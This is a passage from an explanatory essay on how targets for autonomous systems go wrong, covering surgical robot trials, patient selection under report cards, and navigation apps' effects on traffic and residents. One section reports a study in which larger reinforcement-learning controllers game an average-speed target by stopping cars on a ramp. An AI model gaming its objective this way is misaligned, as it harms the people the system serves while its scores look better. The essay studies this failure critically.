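| 3 | Plans the procedure for this patient and carries it out after the surgeon approves | 3 |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | 0 |
| 5 | Performs the whole operation without a human | 0 |

The three robots at Level 3 mill bone for joint replacements, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Bone suits a robot because it keeps its shape, so a plan made before the operation stays accurate during it, whereas bowel moves with every breath and deforms when an instrument touches it. Apart from a few narrow tasks, such as removing prostate tissue with a jet of water, robots that operate on soft tissue by themselves remain experimental.

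The levels are imprecise. Lee and colleagues put the da Vinci, the best-known surgeon-controlled robot, at Level 1, while Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, put it at Level 0. *Surgery 4.0* places robotic bone milling at Level 4. When judging a target, a hospital does better to ask which movements the robot makes without anyone operating the controls than to rely on its level.

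FDA clearance doesn't show whether a robot helps patients, either. For 44 of the 49 robots, the maker only had to demonstrate that its device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lee and colleagues found clinical testing data for 19 of them.

### Bowel stitching in five pigs

Saeidi and colleagues built the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) to join two cut ends of bowel. It tracks markers on the tissue, proposes stitch patterns and waits for an operator to approve one. It then places the stitches between the animal's breaths, and the operator corrects the robot's position when a stitch misses. An August 2026 review, *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, still calls STAR the most advanced preclinical example of this kind of autonomy.

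The researchers tested STAR on four live pigs, and a surgeon operated on a fifth by hand. They examined the joins a week later.

| | STAR (four pigs) | Surgeon (one pig) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Stitches placed correctly at the first attempt | 66% | 57% |
| Width of the opening through the join | 85–95% | 90% |
| Pressure at which the join gave way, in psi (testing stopped at 1.2) | 0.12, 0.23, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 |

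Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons on measures that include leak-free joins. The average leak pressure of STAR's joins was 0.69 psi, but the results varied widely. Two joins held up to the limit of the test, while the others gave way at about a tenth and a fifth of that pressure. The two pigs with weak joins gained weight during the week, and the two with strong joins lost it. Five animals are too few to explain these results, but ranking the operations by weight gain would produce a very different order from ranking them by leak pressure.

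STAR's clearest advantage, measured on artificial bowel, was consistent stitch spacing. The gaps between its stitches varied by 26% of their average, compared with 41% for surgeons using a da Vinci and 45% for surgeons using hand-held instruments. Evenly spaced stitches help to prevent leaks, but they are still a proxy for a sound join. The surgeons also placed their stitches closer together than STAR did.

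### Seventeen tasks on a gallbladder

In 2025, SRT-H succeeded on all eight of its test gallbladders, but it performed only the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder surgery. The Robot Report describes these steps as a string of 17 tasks. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, claim "step-level autonomy". The robot trained on about 18,000 demonstrations and was tested on organs taken from dead pigs.

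The researchers measured the robot's success rate, how long it took and how many times it corrected itself. Electronics360 reports that the robot took longer than a human surgeon, with comparable results. None of these measures could include bleeding, infection or pain, because there was no living patient. Eight successes also don't rule out a high failure rate, since a robot that succeeded only 69% of the time would still complete all eight procedures in about one of every 20 sets of eight.

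The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) notes that a long procedure succeeds only if every task in it does. If each of 17 tasks independently had a 99% chance of success and the robot could not recover from errors, the whole procedure would succeed 84% of the time. At 95% per task, that falls to 42%. SRT-H's ability to correct its mistakes is therefore valuable, and so is a measure that covers the whole procedure.

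### What newer experiments count

Much of the work since then still measures success by completed steps, which can make a robot look more capable than counting completed procedures would. In *Open-H-Embodiment*, Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) report results from two separate suturing tests of their model. It averaged 64% success across the 29 steps of one test and completed the other from start to finish in 25% of trials. The rates aren't directly comparable because the tests differed, but a buyer who saw only the first would probably think the robot much closer to working alone than the second rate suggests.

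A success rate also counts all failures equally. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tests the software behind SRT-H in a simulator, where the failures include missing the duct with the scissors and cutting the wrong tube. A surgeon can try again after a miss, but cutting the wrong tube in a patient can lead to major repair surgery and lasting illness. The researchers run each trial three times and count it as a success if more than half of six labels are favourable. If each run gets two labels, a trial could count as a success even if the robot cut the wrong tube in one of the three runs.

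*EndoRSI* (2026) handles this somewhat better. Its robot steers an endoscope through a pig's windpipe and succeeds if the tip reaches the far end. However, the researchers count emergency stops separately from ordinary failures. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* follows whole operations on live animals and reports a lower workload for the surgeon and a better camera view. These results are useful for a camera assistant, but they mainly describe benefits to the surgeon.

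### Choosing the best of 31 designs

Researchers can over-optimise a poor measure without training the robot on it, if they use it to choose which robot to keep. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this risk by comparing 31 designs for software that removes a rabbit's appendix. The easiest measure to compute was prediction error, meaning how far the software's movements differed from a surgeon's recorded ones. The team also ran each design 16 times in a simulator and counted violations, in which an instrument strayed more than 10 mm from its entry point in the abdominal wall.

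One group of designs differed only in how much of a ready-made vision network the researchers retrained.

| Layers retrained | Prediction error | Runs with a violation | Runs that reached and gripped the tissue without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

Prediction error improves in every row of the table, while violations rise from 6% to 69%. Choosing by lowest error would have picked the most dangerous design. Counting only violations would not have worked either, because a robot that does nothing never commits one. Yee and colleagues chose the design that most often completed the approach without a violation.

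They then retrained that design on recordings of operations on live rabbits and tried it on four more. A surgeon pressed a key to indicate the phase of the operation, because the software had proved unreliable at identifying it. The robot removed the appendix in three rabbits. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped one arm at hand-over, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week with no visible abnormality.

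The results from that day give at least three success rates. The robot completed three of the four operations (75%) and all three in which the software took control (100%), and all four animals survived (100%). The second rate is a fair measure of the software, but a hospital would need the first, because it has to keep a surgeon ready for cases like the fourth.

### Thirty days or five years

For early cervical cancer, surgeons remove the womb, the cervix and some surrounding tissue. They can do this through one large cut, or through several small ones using hand-held instruments or a robot. Many American surgeons thought small cuts were an obvious improvement and began using them for this cancer around 2006.

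In the LACC trial, reported in *Minimally Invasive versus Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy for Cervical Cancer*, Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 631 women to surgery through small cuts or to open surgery. After four and a half years, 86.0% of the women assigned to small cuts were alive and free of cancer, compared with 96.5% of those assigned to open surgery. Three-year survival was 93.8% in the small-cuts group and 99.0% in the open-surgery group.

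Only 15.6% of the minimally invasive operations in LACC used a robot, so the trial provides much stronger evidence about hand-held instruments than about robots. Observational evidence also favored open surgery over minimally invasive surgery as a whole. In a Columbia University study of 2,461 American women, 9.1% of those who had minimally invasive surgery died within four years, compared with 5.3% after open surgery, according to The Swaddle's *Minimally Invasive Surgeries For Early Stage Cervical Cancer Have Lower Survival Rate*. One cancer surgeon quoted there suggests that the surgeons may simply have had more practice at open operations.

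In February 2019 the FDA warned that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of surgical robots for treating or preventing cancer. It said its reviews had generally compared complication rates at 30 days. For cancer, it expected evidence on recurrence and survival over much longer periods.

Karolinska Institutet's *Similar recovery after robot-assisted and open surgery for cervical cancer* (2026) reports early results from RACC, a trial specifically of robotic surgery, which randomly assigned 900 women to robotic or open operations. The robot reduced complications during the operation, though mostly the less serious ones. A month later, complications and recovery differed little between the two groups.

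| When success is measured | Small cuts | Open surgery | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the operation: complications (RACC, all robotic) | 5.7% | 10.0% | Robot |
| After 30 days: complications (RACC, all robotic) | 33.4% | 34.8% | About equal |
| After 4.5 years: alive and free of cancer (LACC, mostly hand-held) | 86.0% | 96.5% | Open surgery |

The last row comes from a different trial, so it doesn't prove that the women in RACC will fare worse with a robot. RACC's researchers are still following the patients to answer its main question, which is about cancer recurrence. Until they report, the table shows only that a hospital could reach a different verdict at each of the three dates.

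Not all later results are unfavourable to the robot. STITCHES's *Robot matches laparoscopy for rectal cancer survival* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 295 patients with low rectal cancer in South Korea. About 92% were alive after five years, whether surgeons had used a robot or hand-held instruments. The trial was small and survival wasn't its main question, so it can't rule out a modest difference.

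The date for measuring outcomes should depend on when the harm is likely to appear. HealthDay's *ASBrS* (2026) reports a trial of robotic mastectomy with 37 patients in each group. At 42 days, serious adverse events had affected 8.1% of the robotic group and 21.6% of the open group. Forty-two days is long enough to judge most wound problems, but far too short to judge whether breast cancer will return. The surgeons left cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue equally often in both groups, which is a mildly reassuring early sign of recurrence risk but can't replace a later count of recurrences.

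### Patients the surgeon turns away

A hospital can also raise its success rate by operating on healthier people. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 800 are at low risk and 200 are at high risk. With the robot, 2% of low-risk patients and 10% of high-risk patients have a serious complication. High-risk patients who are refused robotic surgery get another treatment, and 15% of them have a serious complication.

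| | Accept everyone | Refuse the 200 at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Complications among patients operated on | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) | 16 of 800 (2.0%) |
| Complications among patients refused | – | 30 of 200 (15.0%) |
| Complications among everyone referred | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) | 46 of 1,000 (4.6%) |

Refusing the sicker patients cuts the reported complication rate by almost half but harms ten more people. If the alternative treatment had a 5% complication rate instead of 15%, refusing them would be the right choice because it would spare ten people. The target should therefore count what happens to refused patients. Simply penalizing refusals would push hospitals to operate with the robot even on patients for whom the alternative is safer.

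Heart surgery provides the best evidence that this happens. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards, which listed death rates after bypass operations by hospital or surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national records of elderly patients to compare these states with others. It included all heart attack patients, even those who never had surgery, so surgeons could not improve its figures by avoiding difficult cases. Bypass operations became more common but shifted towards healthier patients. Spending rose and sicker patients had worse outcomes. The paper concludes that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

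In Schneider and Epstein's 1996 survey of Pennsylvania heart specialists, 63% of surgeons said report cards had made them less willing to operate on severely ill patients. The report cards adjusted for patients' recorded risk, but a surgeon can see frailty that the records miss.

Other studies found that report cards improved care. Hannan and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, reported that the risk-adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% to 2.45% between 1989 and 1992. Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths among New York's elderly bypass patients fell faster than in the rest of the country, and that heart attack patients became more likely to get a bypass. Some of this is compatible with Dranove's result, because surgeons can perform more operations while avoiding the sickest people. Publication also plausibly led weak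 hospitals to improve. Researchers disagree about whether those gains outweighed the losses to patients who never appeared in the surgical figures.

All of these studies concern human surgeons with reputations to protect, so it is an inference that an autonomous robot, or the company selling it, would select patients in the same way. Such selection requires only a success rate that ignores refused patients and someone who benefits from raising it. A robot's software could produce the same effect by handing difficult cases back to a surgeon, if those cases were then left out of the robot's record.

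### Trainees and the waiting list

Patients who are refused surgery and patients whose cancer returns bear those losses themselves. A surgical robot also burdens people who may never meet the surgeon.

Trainees are one such group. In open surgery, a surgeon often needs help, so a junior doctor takes part for much of the operation, but a surgeon at a robot's console can do almost everything alone. Beane (2019), in *Shadow Learning*, studied robotic training at American teaching hospitals and found that many trainees mostly watched. The minority who became skilled did so in ways their programmes did not officially approve, such as specialising very early, practising on simulators in place of other training, and operating with little supervision.

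This harms the trainees and the patients they will later treat. Beane observed it with robots that surgeons control, so applying it to autonomous ones is again an inference. The direction of the effect seems clear, however, because an autonomous robot would reduce practice for senior surgeons too. That practice matters in cases like the fourth rabbit's, which needed someone who could finish an appendectomy by hand.

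Theatre time affects people on the waiting list. In a trial of 471 patients with rectal cancer, Jayne and colleagues (2017) found that robotic operations took about 37 minutes longer than those with hand-held instruments and cost about £980 more. Complications were similar. If a theatre is open for eight hours a day and an ordinary operation takes two, including cleaning, it can handle four patients a day. With an extra 37 minutes per operation, it can handle only three, and the fourth patient has to wait for another day.

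Researchers have directly measured the extra theatre time that autonomous robots need, though only in experiments. STAR took 36 minutes longer than the surgeon to join a pig's bowel. Planning and supervision account for about half of that, and the researchers also kept the robot slow for safety. Later versions may well be faster. But a target that rewards speed would create pressure to weaken those precautions, so it is better to penalise the robot for theatre time, as a burden on others, than to include a short operation in the definition of success.

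### Injury reports without a denominator

Hospitals and manufacturers already report device failures to the FDA, but these reports are hard to use as a measure of harm. One example is the TruDi Navigation System, which helps surgeons find their way around the sinuses. Reuters investigated it in an article that Tuoi Tre News republished as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). TruDi guides the surgeon's own instruments, so its record is not direct evidence about autonomous robots.

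Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi. By then the device had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the change, the FDA has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, according to the extract that The Independent Variable (2026) reposted. According to the summary in Ground News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Integra LifeSciences replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi, and that there is "no credible evidence" linking the AI to injuries. Patients who are suing allege that Acclarent lowered its safety standards.

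The jump is large enough to justify an investigation, but it can't settle the dispute because the counts don't include the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi ten times as often after 2021, we would expect about ten times as many reports. Publicity and lawsuits can also make people more likely to file a report, much as trust in the police affects how many crimes victims report. Reuters found at least 1,401 FDA reports involving AI devices, of which at least 115 mentioned software or algorithm problems. Reports that don't mention software may still describe software errors that nobody in the theatre recognised.

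### A draft success measure

A better measure starts from everyone doctors refer for an operation the robot might perform. Its main figure could be the share who, on a date fixed in advance, are alive, free of the disease that brought them in, and without a serious complication. In the example of 1,000 patients, if complications are the only failures, accepting everyone scores 96.4% and refusing the high-risk patients scores 95.4%, so the hospital can no longer gain by turning those patients away.

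One figure can't cover every cost, so the hospital should publish several others beside it:

| What to record | For whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot operated, a surgeon took over, or the hospital refused, and why | Everyone referred | At the decision |
| Unintended injuries, graded by severity | Everyone operated on | During the operation |
| Complications, repeat operations, readmissions and deaths | Everyone referred | 30 days |
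| Pain, physical function and return to normal life | Everyone referred | One month and one year |
| Recurrence and survival, for cancer | Everyone referred | Five years |
| Theatre minutes, full cost, and steps performed by a trainee | Every operation | The same day |

Apart from the problem of how to weight these figures against one another, they are hard to record. Hospitals rarely have a reason to follow patients they have refused, who may go elsewhere for treatment. Someone outside the hospital would therefore have to keep the list of referrals and match it to death records and cancer registers, with patients' consent or a law that allows it. Assessors who don't know which treatment a patient had should grade the complications.

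Even complete records would show only how refused patients fared without the robot, not how they would have fared with it. Parole boards have the same problem with prisoners they never release. Randomly assigning borderline patients to surgery with the robot or treatment without it, when both are reasonable and the patients agree, would show how the two compare for that group.

Comparing treatments on late outcomes also requires far more subjects than current experiments include. Suppose the true share of patients alive and free of cancer at five years is 90% with one treatment and 85% with the other. A trial would need roughly 680 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

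By the time those patients reach five-year follow-up, the maker may have replaced the software many times. Each record therefore has to include the software version used, and somebody has to decide which updates are large enough to make the old results obsolete. A hospital that starts using a robot based on 30-day results should limit it to operations where the main harms appear early, and add cancer surgery only as the later results arrive.

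## Choosing what a navigation app minimises

A navigation app directs so many drivers at once that their routes affect each other, whereas a surgical robot treats one patient at a time. The app estimates the travel time for each short stretch of road between junctions, based on past and current traffic, and searches for the route with the lowest total. If a driver's three possible routes would take 22, 24 and 27 minutes, the app chooses the 22-minute one. It minimises her own travel time and takes other people on the road into account only if they delay her.

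The expected times are forecasts, and the app's own advice can make them wrong. *Three Pillars Towards Next-Generation Routing System* (2024) points out that the traffic prediction ignores the effect of the recommended routes. If an app sends 500 drivers down a clear street, the street may be congested by the time they arrive. Better forecasts would help with that, but individual routing can slow everyone down even when each driver knows exactly how long every road will take.

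### Two roads and three objectives

The standard example is named after Pigou. Every morning the same drivers travel between two places joined by two roads. The first road takes an hour however many drivers use it. The second takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes 15 minutes with a quarter of them and an hour with all of them.

The second road is never slower than the first, so an app that minimises each user's own time sends everyone along it. Then x = 1 and everyone takes an hour, as they would if the second road did not exist.

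An app that minimised all drivers' time would look at the mean instead:

mean time = (1 − x) × 1 + x × x = 1 − x + x²

The mean travel time is lowest at x = 0.5, where half the drivers take an hour, half take 30 minutes, and the mean is 0.75 hours. Nobody is worse off than before. But each driver on the first road could save almost half an hour by switching, so the split lasts only if something stops them. An extra driver on the second road spends x hours there and adds a total of x hours of delay for the other drivers on it, but her app counts only her own travel time.

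Neither objective includes the people who live beside the second road. Suppose each car costs them the equivalent of half an hour in noise, fumes and danger. The total cost per driver is then

1 − x + x² + 0.5x = 1 − 0.5x + x²

which is lowest at x = 0.25.

| What the app minimises | Share on the second road | Mean driving time (hours) | Residents' cost per driver (hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
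| Each user's own time | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| All drivers' time | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| All drivers' time and residents' cost | 25% | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| Nothing (second road closed) | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Switching from the first objective to the second achieves most of the possible gain. But it puts twice as many cars on the residents' road as the best plan does, and once the harm to residents is counted, it does no better than closing that road.

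An app also controls only its own users. If it has 20% of the drivers and sends them all to the first road, the rest will take the second. The mean time falls to 50.4 minutes, but the app's users take 60 minutes while everyone else takes 48, so they would have good reason to switch to another app. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) assume that commercial apps optimise each request separately because they can neither enforce nor predict whether drivers will follow their advice, which puts the best plan for all drivers out of reach.

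Still, diverting those 20% of drivers achieves 64% of the possible saving in driving time, even though it is only two fifths of the ideal diversion. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (2016), Çolak, Lima and González modelled centralised routing and similarly found that giving moderate weight to the social good was enough for significant savings. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) estimates that such a scheme could save up to 30% of the time lost in congestion, or one to three minutes per traveller.

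### Making a shortcut slower

Leonia, New Jersey, is close to one of the bridges into New York City. As Waze became popular, it sent more drivers through the town whenever the highway was busy. Leonia briefly closed its streets to non-local traffic, but the closure turned out to be illegal, according to Kulynych and colleagues. They calculated what a town could do instead with lower speed limits, stop signs, traffic lights and speed bumps.

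Slowing one street moves the through traffic to the next, so to keep it out, every route across town has to take at least as long as the highway. Kulynych and colleagues used a computer to find the set of streets with the shortest total length that would need to be slowed. They did this for Leonia, for Lieusaint in France and for Fremont in California, with limits on how much slower any street could become.

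Crossing Leonia normally takes about 4 minutes, so in the model Waze starts sending drivers through the town when highway traffic slows to about 31 mph. If the town could slow its streets by up to 25%, it could keep those drivers out until highway traffic slowed to 26 mph. If it could slow them by up to 75%, the threshold would fall to 19 mph. Lieusaint takes 7 minutes to cross and has a threshold of 16 mph, which would fall to 10 mph if the town could slow its streets by up to 75%.

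This protection also slows residents, because they use the same streets. The bigger slowdowns lengthened trips within both towns considerably more than the smaller ones did, and Lieusaint's residents lost more time than Leonia's. The diverted cars probably go through another town instead. If traffic on the highway stops completely, driving through town is quicker whatever the town does. Kulynych and colleagues calculated these results and had to assume that Waze always picks the quickest route, because they don't know its algorithm.

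The two-road example shows how wasteful slowing a street can be. Suppose the town adds 45 minutes of delay to the second road. Drivers use it until x + 0.75 = 1, so their share falls to 25%, which is the best share. But everyone now takes an hour, and adding the residents' cost brings the total to 1.13 hours, compared with 1.00 for closing the road. The delay deters drivers by removing the time the road could have saved them, whereas a road charge would deter them without slowing the road. In a real town, closure would also inconvenience residents, visitors and delivery drivers, who all need the streets, and the example leaves this out.

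Cities can also restrict traffic directly. Los Angeles made the steep and narrow Baxter Street one-way after apps turned it into a commuter shortcut, according to RedState's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), a partisan opinion piece. Apps can also inform drivers of official restrictions. Google's *New Maps updates to help you get around Europe more sustainably* describes alerts that tell drivers whether their vehicle may enter a low-emission zone and let them choose another route. Google planned to cover more than 1,000 low-emission and low-traffic zones across Europe.

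### What happens as more drivers use apps

Cornacchia and colleagues tested how the effect of navigation apps changes as more people use them. They used GPS records to estimate morning trips in Florence, Milan and Rome, and collected route recommendations from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. In a traffic simulator, they raised the share of drivers following an app from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, while the other drivers chose routes with imperfect knowledge of the roads. They ran each case ten times.

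In light traffic, apps usually reduced carbon dioxide emissions, and the reduction grew as more drivers used them. In heavy traffic, the results depended on the city. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom kept reducing emissions up to full adoption, by 19–22%. In Florence, the reduction was largest when 70–80% of drivers used an app. In Rome, it was largest at 40% adoption for Google Maps and 20% for Bing Maps. Above those levels, the benefit shrank and then reversed, until emissions were 2.2% higher with Google Maps and 9.1% higher with Bing Maps than with no app.

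The apps tend to suggest similar routes for similar trips, so drivers converge on the same roads. At full adoption, drivers in Florence used 12–14% fewer stretches of road than they did without apps. The share of emissions on highways and other main roads, which make up about 6% of the network, rose from 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome. In the simulator, noise and other pollutants rose and fell almost exactly with carbon dioxide, so people living beside main roads would be exposed to more noise and air pollution. Cornacchia and colleagues note that these neighbourhoods are often on the edge of the city.

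This seems to contradict Leonia's experience, where the complaint was that apps took drivers off the highway. The results may differ partly because the simulation used routes for typical traffic and deliberately excluded live conditions such as accidents. Apps are most likely to send drivers through a town when the highway is unusually slow. Even in ordinary conditions, 16% of highway-based routes have a quicker alternative, according to a finding cited in *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (2025). An app could therefore concentrate traffic on main roads overall and still overwhelm a particular side street.

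The estimated benefit of apps also depends on how badly people choose routes without them. In the main results, simulated drivers without an app misjudged the travel time on each stretch of road by a random factor of up to five. Cornacchia and colleagues also tested factors of three and seven and got consistent results.

Google's researchers reached a more favourable conclusion in an earlier simulation of Salt Lake City, *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021). They estimated that users saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their emissions, rising to 12.5% and 3.4% among those the app moved to a different route. They simulated the light traffic of the Covid-19 pandemic and expected larger savings once congestion returned. The Rome results give some reason to doubt that, at least where most drivers use an app. The savings for users also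 don't show how the app affected everyone else.

The evidence on crashes and side streets is less complete. Cornacchia and colleagues cite research in which some routing strategies reduced the risk of accidents, and other research in which routing moved traffic from highways to local streets, parks and tourist spots, but they did not include crashes in their own simulation.

### Fuel-saving routes

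Google has mainly responded to criticism about pollution by offering routes that use less fuel. It compares the savings to taking more than 630,000 petrol cars off the road for a year. Google also reports that 45 million people in Brazil took a fuel-efficient route in September 2025.

These routes minimise each driver's own emissions, so Pigou's problem recurs, with fuel in place of time. The University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies' *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance* explains that if many drivers take their own lowest-emission route, they change where congestion forms, and cars emit more per mile in congestion. Total emissions can therefore be higher than necessary even though each driver has the greenest route available to her.

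In the Italian simulations, TomTom's fuel-saving option followed broadly the same pattern as the ordinary apps. It did better in Rome, where its emissions were lowest at 70% adoption and it was not among the services that ended up worse than no app. A fuel-saving route probably improves on the fastest route in many cases, but an operator can't work out the city's saving by adding up individual savings.

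### Google's trial of routing for the whole network

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports a live trial that went further, in which Google changed Google Maps in ten US cities over six months. In each city, the researchers picked about 100 often-congested stretches of road and added a penalty to them in the app's calculation. For example, if a route through a bottleneck takes 30 minutes and an alternative takes 30 and a half, a one-minute penalty makes the app recommend the alternative.

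The researchers turned the penalty on for a whole city on some days and off on others. If they had applied it to random drivers instead, the comparison group would also have had clearer roads, and the benefit would have looked smaller than it was.

The change affected under 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted roads, and by about 0.35% across all the roads that gained or lost traffic. Los Angeles had the largest rise on the targeted roads, about 4.6%, according to unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026). The same article says the alternative routes took about 30 seconds longer on average than the fastest ones.

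RedState, citing Google's paper, reports that the trial saved an average of 0.25% of trip time. For 100 drivers who each travel for half an hour, that is 450 seconds in total. At most two of them would be diverted, losing about 60 seconds between them. The total saving is larger than that loss, but it averages 4.5 seconds per driver, which a typical driver would not notice.

The environmental benefit is also small and less certain. unwire.hk reports an estimated saving of more than 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide per city each year, which it equates to the emissions of about 200 cars. iCulture's *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden* notes that the researchers calculated this saving and did not measure it.

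RedState objects that Google diverted drivers without asking them and that outsiders can't inspect the traffic data. The lack of access to the data matters for anyone who wants to rely on the result, although a journal did review the paper. The lack of consent is a stronger argument against the secrecy than against the detours, because drivers on the fastest route also delay other people without asking them. But drivers use the app because they expect it to put their own time first, and Google could tell them when it doesn't.

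A larger diversion might not produce larger gains. When a road gets faster, people who would have stayed at home or taken a train may start to drive on it, which planners call induced demand. Port, in *Google'i eksperiment kasvatas suurlinnades liikluskiirust paar protsenti*, remarks that the diverted drivers would then have made their sacrifice for nothing. Alexandre Bayen, one of the paper's authors, told reporters that the team kept the changes small partly to avoid induced demand. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting it, because the treatment was switched on and off from day to day and drivers had little chance to form new habits.

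For residents, the most important design choice was to require that alternative routes use similar types of road. In San Francisco, the app moved some drivers from Highway 101 to Interstate 280, not to side streets. This is a useful safeguard, but the results cover speed, travel time, fuel and emissions, not noise or crashes near the roads that received more cars. In the two-road example, Google moved from the first objective towards the second but still left out harm to residents.

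Google has not disclosed whether it told cities about the trial, so they may not have known. Ricardo Olea, a San Francisco traffic engineer, said that apps sometimes send drivers down residential streets unsuited to through traffic, and that the real remedy for congestion is fewer cars. A California bill, AB 2015, would require the state to study how navigation apps affect highways and local roads, including whether they affect safety or shift congestion, and to report by January 2028. In September 2026 the bill was awaiting the governor's decision.

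### The cars left on the ramp

An operator that wants to improve traffic for everyone still has to choose a measure of good traffic. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) showed that a reasonable choice can turn out badly. In one simulation, cars on a ramp try to join a highway. Software controls the acceleration of some self-driving cars, and the other cars follow a standard model of human driving. The true goal is a short average commute without much hard acceleration, but the target uses average speed in place of commute time.

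Small neural networks learned to let the self-driving cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks scored better by stopping the self-driving cars on the ramp so that nobody merged. The passengers in those cars were stuck, while the human drivers already on the highway went faster. Because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, average speed rose even though the average commute became much longer.

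Both can happen, as in this invented example. Twenty cars each have 2 km to drive, 18 of them on the highway and two on the ramp. If the two merge, all 20 travel at 50 km/h and take 2.4 minutes. If the two stop on the ramp, the other 18 travel at 60 km/h and take 2 minutes each. While the two are stopped, the average speed of the 20 cars is (18 × 60 + 2 × 0) / 20 = 54 km/h. If they wait 10 minutes and then drive at 60 km/h, they take 12 minutes each, and the average travel time for all 20 rises to 3 minutes.

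The switch from merging to stopping was abrupt, so a city that tested a smaller neural network would have had little warning of what a larger one would do. Pan and colleagues suggest using software to compare a new controller's behaviour with a trusted one's, but their best detector scored only 71% on this task, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

Pan and colleagues tried three other faulty targets in traffic simulations. Giving too little weight to hard acceleration did no harm, but giving too little weight to lane changes did, and so did measuring speed only near the merge. A navigation operator could easily make the last mistake. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that finds it too expensive to monitor every road, so it monitors speeds only on highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

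In the ramp simulation, average speed was a poor measure from the start because it was negatively correlated with the true goal, and checking that correlation would have exposed the problem. In most of the other cases where the true result got worse, the target and the true goal were positively correlated, so the same check would have been falsely reassuring.

### Rough measures for wider effects

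A company that ran a large fleet of self-driving cars could decide every car's route, while a navigation app can only suggest one. Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, proposes that such companies measure their effects on the rest of the city and include them among their targets. He covers people's access to places, the environment, local communities, infrastructure, business and traffic law, and offers simple formulas for others to refine.

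| Effect | Proposed measure | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access to food | Number of homes from which people would choose a shop with good food over the easiest alternative | The fleet makes shops with bad food harder to reach |
| Air pollution | People near the exhaust pipe, with more weight on those closest | Cars take long detours past fewer people and burn more fuel |
| Street markets | Average number of shops a pedestrian visits while pausing for passing cars | Cars move to a street where nobody counts pedestrians |
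| Road wear | Discomfort and damage on trips over many years | Cars always take the best surface, so every road needs repair at once |
| Local business | Visits to each business | The fleet favours some businesses over others |

Gilbert himself raises the problems with food, road wear and business. He argues that a trade-off between businesses exists whether or not anyone measures it, and that without a measure the company settles it privately or by accident.

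His pollution measure adds a penalty for every second a car spends near each person, inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Suppose a town street has 40 people about 10 metres from the cars, and a highway has 40 people about 40 metres away. Each second adds 40/100 = 0.4 on the street and 40/1,600 = 0.025 on the highway, so four minutes in town adds 96 and five minutes on the highway adds 7.5. An app that included this measure would send drivers through town only if that saved a lot of time.

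Gilbert also measures induced demand, assuming that people take a trip if it is worth more to them than the fare plus the cost of their time. Someone who values her time at £15 an hour would not take a 40-minute trip that is worth £8 to her and has a £2 fare, because it would cost her £12 in total. If she could work or sleep in a self-driving car, an hour of travel might cost her only £6. The trip would then cost £6 including the fare, and she would go. A fleet of self-driving cars could therefore reduce emissions per trip but increase total emissions because people travel more.

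He argues that a simplistic measure of an effect is better than none, and compares his approach to the Human Development Index, which combined life expectancy, education and living standards. That index was imperfect, but it led development economists to look beyond national income.

The two-road example largely supports him. The true cost to residents in the example is 0.5 hours per car. If the operator guesses 0.3, it sends 35% of drivers down the second road and the total cost is 0.95 hours. If it guesses 0.8, it sends 10% and the total is 0.96. Both guesses do better than leaving residents out, which gives a total of 1.00, and so does any other guess above zero and below twice the true cost.

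But this works only because nobody lives beside the first road. Suppose people do, and they too lose half an hour for each car that passes. The best split is then 50% on each road, with a total of 1.25 hours. An operator that ignored all residents would choose the same split. If it counted only the residents of the second road, it would send 75% of drivers past the homes on the first, and the total would rise to 1.31 hours. An operator that relies on complaints could easily make this mistake, because residents of a quiet street may complain more about new traffic than people who have always lived beside a main road.

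## Putting omitted costs into the objective

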